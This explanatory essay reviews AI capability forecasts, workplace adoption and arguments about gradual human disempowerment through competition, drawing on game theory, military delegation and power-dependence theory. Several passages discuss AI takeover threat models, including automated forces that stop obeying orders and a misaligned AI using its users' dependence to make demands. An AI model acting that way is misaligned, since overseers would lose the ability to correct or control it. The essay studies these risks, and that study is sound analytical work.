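In January 2026, Cotra published her AI forecasts for the end of the year on Planned Obsolescence. The measurable ones have mostly proved too low, which supports the impression that AI is moving quickly.

METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, when the record was just under five. By March she had written on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, though with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. In November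 her colleagues Kinniment, Shetty and others reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

Cotra also expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). She forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $110 billion a year by December, up from $30.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) found that frontier companies' revenue was growing at an annualized rate of 8x, compared with 4.7x in 2025. Revenue is evidence of use, and it suggests that customers find AI worth paying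 for even where its effect on their profits is hard to see.

Cotra also chose ten tasks, five of which she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five of which it probably would not. Her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status as of the 13th of that month:

| Field | Easier task (about 80% likely) | Harder task (about 20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
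| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game or a very good visual novel: not done |
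| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Cotra hesitated over the mathematics paper because several people told her that AI agents could find proofs but not explain them well enough to write it. That doubt has since weakened. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error.

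Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). It had managed about four by mid-August. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Planning a wedding is the best guide to whether AI could run an organisation, because running a ministry has more in common with it than with solving an olympiad problem. A wedding planner has to haggle with caterers, keep to a budget and cope when somebody cancels, and Cotra expected AI agents' poor reliability and judgement to "really bite hard" on such a task.

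In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would reach her milestone of "full automation of AI R&D" by the end of the year, and in March she still thought 10% was about right. METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of training on its own, so it is very unlikely that AI had reached this milestone by early November.

### Businesses, workers and jobs

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees surveyed in the third quarter of 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Many employees who use AI could therefore probably stop right away without much trouble.

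The benefits to companies are also uneven. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. A company that gains nothing from AI has no advantage over one that refuses it. But AI can give companies an advantage that doesn't show up in their profits. If every firm in an industry uses it to cut costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass all the savings on to customers. A firm that refused AI would then struggle to match its rivals' prices, even though they were no more profitable than before.

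Software developers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. The extra code may have improved existing products, or it may have been waiting for people to test it and decide whether to release it. Either way, a developer without AI would be at much less of a disadvantage in releasing software than in writing code.

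If employers were replacing people with AI, the effect should eventually appear in employment data. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

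The report lists AI as a possible cause, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because in the spring of 2023 AI agents still failed at about one small step in ten and could hardly have done an office job. Tawil cites stronger evidence from Stanford researchers, who compared occupations by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others by late 2025, while older workers' employment had not changed. Other economists dispute that AI is responsible. Even if it is, the workers affected have the least say in how their companies are run.

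### Who still decides

Companies have mostly used AI to prepare work that a person then approves. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on dozens of interviews that a team at MIT conducted between 2023 and 2025 at more than 20 large companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. It reports that people at these companies were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. At the investment firm MFS, staff used to collect answers from experts around the company whenever a potential client sent a list of questions. The firm planned for AI to draft the answers from previously approved material and for staff to correct them. An insurer wanted its field agents to review summaries of its manuals instead of searching the manuals themselves.

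The study found that AI systems had no consistent effect on how much skill people needed. Some systems let novices do the work of experienced staff, while others required as much expertise as before, or more, to check the output. Employers were largely free to choose between these arrangements, so competition had not yet forced them all into the same one. However, the companies were mainly established industry leaders, the interviewees were often managers, and the interviews ended before the much more capable agents of 2026 appeared.

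A supervisor may also decide very little. Someone who approves all the drafts unread has only formal authority over what the company sends out, without the real influence of someone who rewrites a third of them. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention if an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. Supervisors may therefore not always use the authority they have.

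Senior executives make little direct use of AI. According to the staffing firm Kelly Services, a working paper co-authored by the economist Nick Bloom found that 69% of chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior leaders used AI at work for less than an hour a week, and 28% did not use it at all. These executives are evidently not asking AI to make their decisions, but they may still rely on it if their staff could no longer prepare options for them without it.

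### Heavy use and being unable to stop

None of these surveys shows whether a company would collapse without AI or only be inconvenienced. A ministry might draft every letter with AI and save its clerks an hour a day, but if it stopped, the letters would only go out a little later. Another ministry might use AI just once a year, to model the budget, but have nobody left who could do the modelling without it. The first would look far more dependent in a survey of how often people use AI.

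An experiment at Procter & Gamble comes closer to measuring dependence, because it randomly assigned employees to work on real product problems with or without AI. According to Tawil, individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. A rival without AI could therefore have kept up by assigning a team to each problem. A rich company could afford that, at least while AI helped each employee only as much as a few extra colleagues would.

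To find out whether companies can still do without AI, researchers would have to follow some that stopped using it and see whether they lost their customers. For war and government, researchers would have to compare states, and a state that suspected it needed AI to win would be unlikely to give it up for a study.

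## Why would people hand over decisions they would rather keep?

Most companies that use AI still have a person approve its output. Their managers may want to keep this check but drop it anyway, because they have to compete with managers who don't require it.

Suppose two lenders use the same AI to assess business loans, and each has credit officers review the AI's recommendations before customers get an answer. The review takes a day and adds to the cost of every loan. One lender then lets the AI approve loans on its own. Its customers get an answer within a minute and pay slightly less interest. It makes more bad loans than before, but it wins enough new business to cover the losses. The other lender loses customers, and its officers cost more per loan because they have fewer loans to review. Its directors still believe that a person should look at every application, but the lender will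 keep shrinking until they let the officers go. After that, neither lender has an advantage. Customers still pay the lower rates, and both lenders lose money on bad loans that the officers would have caught.

### A game between two firms

The same story can be modeled as a game. The table gives one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
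|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops review | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Dropping review earns more in both cases, so both firms drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both boards understand the table.

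If a regulator enforces a fine of 5 for dropping review, the bottom row changes to 9 and 2. Keeping review now pays better in both cases (10 against 9, and 4 against 2), so both firms keep it and nobody pays the fine. But without the fine, a firm gains 4 by dropping review while its rival keeps it, so a fine of 5 deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 80%. That may be hard to achieve, because the records of credit officers who approve everything unread look much like those of officers who read.

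Firms that compete year after year might keep review without a regulator. Suppose each firm keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. The first to drop review then gains 4 in that year and loses 3 in every later year. Dropping it first isn't worthwhile for a firm that values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 57 cents today (4/7), and most firms are at least that patient. However, the arrangement requires each firm to notice when the other drops review. It is also fragile if there are fifty lenders, or if a new one can enter the market without ever hiring a credit officer.

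The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose unreviewed AI made such expensive mistakes that a firm earned only 8 if it was the only one to drop review, and 3 if both did. Both firms would then keep review without any fine. If each firm earned 12 after both dropped review, they would be glad to be rid of it, and only outsiders might have reason to object. Much of the disagreement about whether people will hand over their decisions is about which payoffs are realistic.

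### Selection by growth

Competition can also remove human review from an industry without changing a single manager's mind. Suppose firms that let AI decide without human sign-off start with 10% of a market and grow 10% a year faster than the rest. After t years their share is

s = (0.1 × 1.1^t) / (0.1 × 1.1^t + 0.9)

which is about 22% after 10 years and 66% after 30. Every firm might keep the policy it started with, and most of the market would still end up without human sign-off.

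The outcome depends on how large the growth gap is and whether it lasts. If firms without sign-off grew only 2% a year faster, they would hold 17% of the market after 30 years, and regulators would have decades to decide what they thought of it. If they grew 30% a year faster, they would hold 61% after 10 years. Firms with reviewers could narrow the gap by copying everything else that makes their rivals fast, or by reviewing only the largest loans.

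### From one market to a whole society

In *What failure looks like* (2019), written well before AI agents were useful, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how such pressures could spread through a whole society. He started from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes rather than preventing crime, or raising someone's wealth on paper rather than their real control over resources. He expected companies, police forces and legislators to use AI to pursue the measurable goals. People would correct the worst results for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to correct without more AI.

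Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". People would get richer, at least at first, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Some states might try to stop, but they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he said a late change of mind would not help because people who had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees would have no other way to get it done. The AIs would also be collectively powerful enough to stop them from going back.

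The AI researcher Andrew Critch focused on competition itself in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his "Production Web" story, companies buy software that advises managers, then find it can do the managers' jobs. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other until they can operate with no input from anyone else. By then, even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.

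Critch then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and once more with banks that automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time, which is why he calls the process robust and agent-agnostic. It tends to reach the same result whoever takes each step. Shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. In the version with the banks, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them. Those countries boom, and the strict ones have to loosen theirs too or lose importance.

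A good objection to the Production Web is that competition alone would not make a company work against its shareholders. A company whose AI did what they wanted could trade as quickly as any other and hand over the profits for them to spend as they liked. Critch's companies go wrong partly because training gives them opaque objectives that only loosely match what anyone intended, so his story involves misaligned AI as well as competition.

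### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operator asked. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, and distinguish two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer an institution, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control comes from the institution's need for people. A factory that can't run without workers has to pay them enough to turn up, whether or not anyone demands it.

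Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control matters more than people realise, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaces people removes implicit control directly and also weakens explicit control, because a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies mostly make things people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches people as wages. AI systems would also make more decisions about investment and suppliers, so people would have less influence over production even as owners.

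The paper describes three pressures besides competition. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while an expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer companies that rely on AI. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, while few such rules apply to AI. And when companies and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it. This last pressure could make the handover hard to reverse. If the lenders stopped training credit officers, in ten years they might have nobody able to review a loan, even if they wanted a person to decide.

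Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them even for necessities. Relative disempowerment could easily be mistaken for success, since GDP would be growing quickly.

The argument about culture is that AI systems remove a limit on which ideas survive. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without human help. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies would later adopt the same persona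 after a few lines of prompting. This is a weak example of culture spreading without people, because Sydney became famous by entertaining human readers, but it does show that a character nobody designed can pass from one company's AI to another's.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. Governments would have reason to allow this because their rivals would be doing the same. AI officials would also be cheap and, if they stayed under control, would not build power bases of their own. Elected politicians could keep their formal authority while asking AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what existing law means. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), however, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence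 does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using whichever of the three systems still served people to repair the others would only shift the problem from one system to another. If wages collapsed, for example, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the government would then live off it, just when it needed them less, and AI companies would have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the government tried to protect people from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they read, including what they read about the government.

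The links between these systems can also work in people's favour. Voters angry about losing their jobs can elect a government that restrains the companies, and companies can defend customers against an overbearing state. The paper claims that the links are neutral about human values, which is a reason not to count on them for protection but doesn't show that they will make things worse. To argue that they will, the paper relies on its claim that the incentives to replace people point the same way in all three systems at once.

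### Good advice and a high estimate of doom

People might be able to avoid handing over decisions they would rather keep if everyone had an AI adviser that understood how this happens and was truly on their side. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that this is the biggest reason for hope, but he also gave two reasons why it might not be enough. Everyone can see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as happened before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have advisers that would help them organise an effective protest.

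In the two-firm game, good advice can leave both firms worse off. Each firm's adviser, if loyal and aware of the payoffs, would tell it to drop review, but both firms would do better to negotiate a binding agreement to keep it. Duvenaud expects AI to make such agreements easier, but he also expects people's influence to decline in the meantime. The outcome depends on whether people can still shape the agreements by the time they become possible.

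Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, recorded in August 2025. The title of another interview, Shapira's *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gives a higher figure. Both figures cover an AI takeover or a coup as well as gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual loss that ends in something faster, such as a coup. He did not derive the numbers from a model that others could check, so they mainly show how seriously one of the idea's originators takes it.

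### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that speed up the loss of control and none that slow it down. Jedlička finds this implausible because workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

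Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI, so he thinks a single worldwide slide towards disempowerment is unlikely. Within countries, he imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and movements that want to stop it.

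Jedlička suggests that the conflict could begin before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. People who believe that AI is about to make them powerless may act early enough to prevent that. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

In the two-firm game, resistance works like the fine. Strikers, customers or voters can make a firm lose more than the 4 it would gain by dropping review. But they have to do the same to its competitors, or business will move to the firms they can't reach. Screenwriters could bargain with the studios because the studios needed scripts and had few other places to get them. Better AI would take away that kind of advantage. The Luddites resisted fiercely but failed to get rid of the looms.

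Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but fail, partly because AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they say too little about this, but he accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolution. His argument is therefore more convincing against a smooth decline than against decline itself.

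Resistance has a much better chance early, because people can still withhold work that others need. If unions and voters won limits on AI in the next few years, and those limits survived after a competing country loosened its own, that would support Jedlička. Critch's story would look more accurate if protests grew but governments kept adding exemptions to avoid losing business.

### Would organisations give up control?

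Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubt that the pressure is as strong as it seems. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

Their first argument is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly identifying cases that doctors already knew about. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a different reason.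 Owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work, so the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics.

They also argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep control. Of four American companies that developed self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. In terms of the game, a firm that drops review while its rival keeps it earns less than 10, because accidents cost the firm more than it saves.

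Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person will either become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they consider approving every decision an extreme form of oversight. A lender could instead audit its AI before using it, monitor the results, limit how much the AI can lend in a day and have it stop automatically if defaults rise. These controls cost far less than reading every application, so firms that use them would grow almost as fast as firms with no controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

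If they are right, people will hand over individual decisions but keep the power to change how AI makes them. The lender's directors would no longer know why a particular bakery was refused a loan, but they could still tell the AI to lend more to bakeries.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest where the people who make mistakes don't suffer the consequences. They acknowledge this, using social media as an example. When a car crashes, everyone knows whose car it was, but it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed a teenager, so neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain the companies. They reply that regulation has ended races to the bottom on safety before, in steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, by making companies bear the cost of poor safety.

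Caution may also fade as AI improves. Hospitals had good reason to distrust a tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, but they would have less reason to distrust one that missed fewer cases than their doctors did. If firms that give AI more freedom keep growing faster than the rest, slow adoption only delays the result. Even with a growth advantage of 2% a year, these firms would eventually take over the market, although they would need more than a century to reach half of it, and laws, technology and the firms themselves could change greatly in that time.

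In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position after a year and a half of rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

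The essay also criticises people who want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. In medicine, for example, slow clinical trials could hold back the benefits of AI, so Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to speed up drug testing. This is sensible, but it complicates their case, because an institution that adapts quickly can hand decisions to AI sooner as well as regulate it better. If slow institutions help keep people in charge, reformers will have to decide which delays are worth keeping.

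The two sides make different predictions about ordinary industries:

| What to observe | Favours Narayanan and Kapoor | Favours Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of otherwise similar firms with and without strong controls on AI | Firms with strong controls grow as fast or faster | Firms with weak controls grow faster for years, even after paying for their mistakes |
| What happens after a serious AI failure | Customers leave and the firm tightens its controls | The firm pays a fine and carries on |
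| What auditors do as AI decisions multiply | They regularly find faults and get systems changed | They approve nearly everything, or rely on AI to tell them what to approve |

The 2025 essay also makes a more directly testable prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The tie between bots and professional forecasters in the summer of 2026 is consistent with this prediction. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would count against it, and would remove one reason to think that a minister's own judgement will stay competitive.

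### Why military command is the hardest case

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission because nobody can reliably fine a great power for dropping human review, so states that want arms control have to find another way to enforce it.

Militaries first delegate the decisions that people are too slow to make. Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at a kilometre per second. If an officer needs 20 seconds to understand the screen and 15 to decide, the missile arrives before she has decided. For this reason, navies have for decades had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The officer still decides when to switch them on, which gives her real control as long as missiles are rare and easy to recognise.

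The pressure could then move up the chain of command. If the other side's AI moves its drones faster than a commander can approve plans, she might approve general rules in advance and let her own AI apply them. She would still choose the objectives, but she would rely on the AI to tell her how the battle was going and which objectives were achievable. People could keep the decision to go to war for longer, because it need not be made in minutes. But if a government feared that an AI-directed first strike could destroy its forces before its ministers met, it would be tempted to delegate part of that decision too.

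A state may give in to this pressure even if it doesn't want an advantage. Suppose two states prefer human command, and each values the outcome at 10 if both keep it. If only one automates, it gets 9, because it is safe but dislikes the arrangement, and the other gets 0. If both automate, they get 5 each. Unlike the lenders, each state will keep human command if it is sure the other will. If it puts the probability of that at q, it expects 10q from keeping human command and 9q + 5(1 − q) from automating. Keeping human command is therefore better only if the state is more than 5/6, or about 83%, confident that the other will keep it too.

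It is hard to know whether humans still make the decisions in a rival's army. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a human approved the targets. States also have little experience to correct their fears, because an army may go decades without fighting an equal, whereas a lender finds out within a few years whether dropping human review of loans was a mistake. Generals therefore have to act on guesses about what the other side is doing, and political rhetoric can affect those guesses. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A foreign general who believed that would find it hard to argue for slower, human command.

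Leaders have selfish reasons to keep people in the chain of command. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president still has to persuade a lot of soldiers, and anyone who doubts him can phone a soldier to check. If the army consists of robots, he only needs to control the system that gives them orders. A president who fears a coup might therefore prefer human officers, even if they are slower. But if he were confident of controlling the system, he might prefer robots, since they wouldn't refuse an order.

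That confidence could be mistaken. Christiano's 2019 post describes military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. They may try to respond forcefully, but they have to rely on the same kind of system to do so. Until then, they would have kept their formal authority and might not have known that they had lost control of their forces.

Mistakes in war can also do great harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about caution partly applies here. An army that shoots down an airliner or its own aircraft has a strong reason to restrict its AI. But it will weigh such mistakes against the risk of losing the war, and it can keep many of them secret. The best test would be a long war in which one side was losing and believed that human approval was slowing it down. If that side still required human approval, that would be strong evidence that competition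 does not always make people hand over decisions to AI.

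## How does this differ from relying on electricity, computers or human experts?

Humans already cannot exercise power without electricity, just as they could not without AI systems in the obsolescence regime. Governments need electricity to collect taxes, and armies need it to win modern wars. Most people also rely on experts to set broken bones, mend boilers and draft laws. Hardly anyone wants to give up this dependence on machines and specialists, because it has made people richer, healthier and in most ways freer. Anyone who worries about depending on AI therefore has to explain why it would be worse than these existing forms of dependence.

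*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry that technology weakens human abilities back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Critics later feared much the same from the printing press, the calculator and the search engine, and human ability did not collapse. Margondai and colleagues still think AI is different, for three reasons. AI can take over judgement itself, not just one narrow function as a calculator does. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them for as long as possible, which nobody did with calculators. Finally, a personalised AI system learns more about its users while they get less practice.

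AI has to be compared with human experts as well as with tools, because the traits that distinguish it from a calculator don't distinguish it from a person. A private secretary who has worked for a minister for ten years also exercises judgement, wants to keep her job and knows the minister's habits, and he may be lost without her.

### Five tests

The table compares six things that people rely on. "General AI" means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a professional. The systems of late 2026 reach that level in some fields but not in others.

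| | Does it carry out decisions or make them? | Can the user judge the result? | Can it pursue aims of its own? | Does it need people to run it? | Can the user go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Carries them out | Yes, at once | No | Yes | A household can, a city can't |
| Pocket calculator | Carries them out | Yes, with a rough estimate | No | Yes | Yes, with practice |
| Satellite navigation | Picks the route, but not the destination | Mostly, on arrival | No | Yes | Yes, with a map and practice |
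| Surgeon | Makes them, with the patient's consent | Only partly | Yes | Is a person | Patients can change surgeons but not do without one |
| Civil service | Makes many of them | Partly, with help from courts and auditors | Yes | Consists of people | Governments can replace officials but not do without them |
| General AI | Both | Less and less as it overtakes the user | Yes, if alignment fails | Yes today, perhaps not later | Usually today, unclear later |

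Electricity does badly on the last test, whether people could go back to living without it. If a city of ten million people lost power for good, the water pumps would stop and most residents would have to leave. Irreversible dependence is therefore not new, and being irreversible doesn't alone make a dependence dangerous. Electricity is fairly safe to depend on because it has no aims, anyone can see whether it is working, and thousands of people have to come to work to keep it running.

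People already hand decisions over to human experts. A patient under anaesthetic lets a surgeon decide what to cut, and she may never be able to tell whether he did it well. The surgeon also has his own aims, such as earning a good living. But other surgeons can review his work, and he can lose his licence.

The civil service is the closest precedent for depending on general AI. Ministers depend on thousands of officials who know more than they do, draft most of what they sign and often outlast them in office. Officials do pursue their own aims, but they live under the laws they draft, and their relatives pay the taxes. If some of them tried to turn the state against the public, others could leak the plan, resign or refuse to carry it out.

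Each of the earlier examples has at least one safeguard of this kind. Electricity has no aims, and a civil service is made up of people. General AI could be the first thing people depend on that makes decisions they can't judge, pursues its own aims and doesn't need them to keep it running. On each of these points, AI differs only in degree from at least one earlier example, but the combination of all three would be a difference in kind.

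That combination doesn't exist yet. People still mine the ore, build the chip factories and repair the power plants, and even on Cotra's forecast, AI production will need them into the 2030s. If alignment succeeds, AI's aims will not conflict with those of the people it serves, and this will remain an important safeguard however few people are needed to run it.

For now, relying on AI differs from relying on experts mainly in degree, but the difference can matter. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another who trained elsewhere, while a second copy of the same AI model would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Even mediocre officials in a civil service make different mistakes from one another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may all fail together if they share models or infrastructure.

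### Who holds the power?

A dependence can also be dangerous because of who controls the thing people depend on. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relationship, and defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. It equals B's dependence on A:

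P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants something that A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson left the exact formula to be determined by experiment.

Suppose a tax ministry uses one company's AI to assess tax returns. If three other companies sell equally good systems and the ministry can switch over a weekend, the company has little power over the ministry, however good its AI is. If switching takes two years and the ministry has dismissed its human assessors, the company could double the price and the ministry would have to pay. The ministry has some power too, because the company wants its fees, but a company with thousands of customers loses little if one leaves. Emerson called this difference in power between the two sides the "power advantage".

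In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) use Emerson's theory to argue that a company, as the AI's owner, gains power over its customers when the AI remembers their dealings far better than they do. For example, when a customer disputes a refused loan, the company can quote old conversations that the customer has no record of. A better memory could favour either side, but Dorri and Zwick think that in today's digital markets it overwhelmingly favours companies. It probably also makes customers more dependent, since a rival's assistant would start with no record of them. A right to download and delete these records would reduce both problems.

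Unlike electricity, an AI system could itself hold power over the people who rely on it. In Emerson's account, A's power over B shows only when A demands something that B doesn't want to give. Electricity makes no demands, although a government that controls a pipeline may. An aligned AI adds to the power of the people it serves and makes no demands of its own. But a misaligned AI that could withhold its work would have power over its users, and over its owner too if the owner relied on it. Emerson defined power as a potential, so the AI could have this power for years before it made a demand and anyone noticed.

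Sometimes nobody has the upper hand. Suppose two rival states run their armies with an AI model that anyone can download. No company can cut them off, but neither state can safely stop using the model while the other carries on, so each depends on the other's restraint. In Emerson's terms, their power is balanced, but he stressed that balance doesn't cancel power out. He suggested it might make sense to speak of both parties "being controlled by the relation itself". This describes the competition in Critch's stories well, where people have nobody to vote out or bargain with.

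Emerson's theory also implies four ways to even out an unequal relationship, which the tax ministry could try:

- It could want less from the company, for instance by simplifying the tax code until people could assess returns again.
- It could find alternatives, such as a second supplier or a staff of human assessors.
- It could make the company want something that only the ministry can give, such as official recognition.
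- It could join with other customers, so that the company could not easily replace them all.

The last two work only as long as the company needs something from its customers.

Emerson distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less, but the relationship stays as unequal as before. Margondai and colleagues predict something similar for AI, which they call "preference inversion", in which people who can't manage without AI come to experience their dependence as a preference. That would make the dependence more pleasant but harder to end, because contented people have little reason to pay for alternatives.

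Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI doesn't permanently disempower people if they keep effective decision rights, institutions that can change the arrangement, and a replacement for the AI. The most obvious replacement is people doing the work themselves, if they still know how.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was used, so the same doctors worked both with and without AI.

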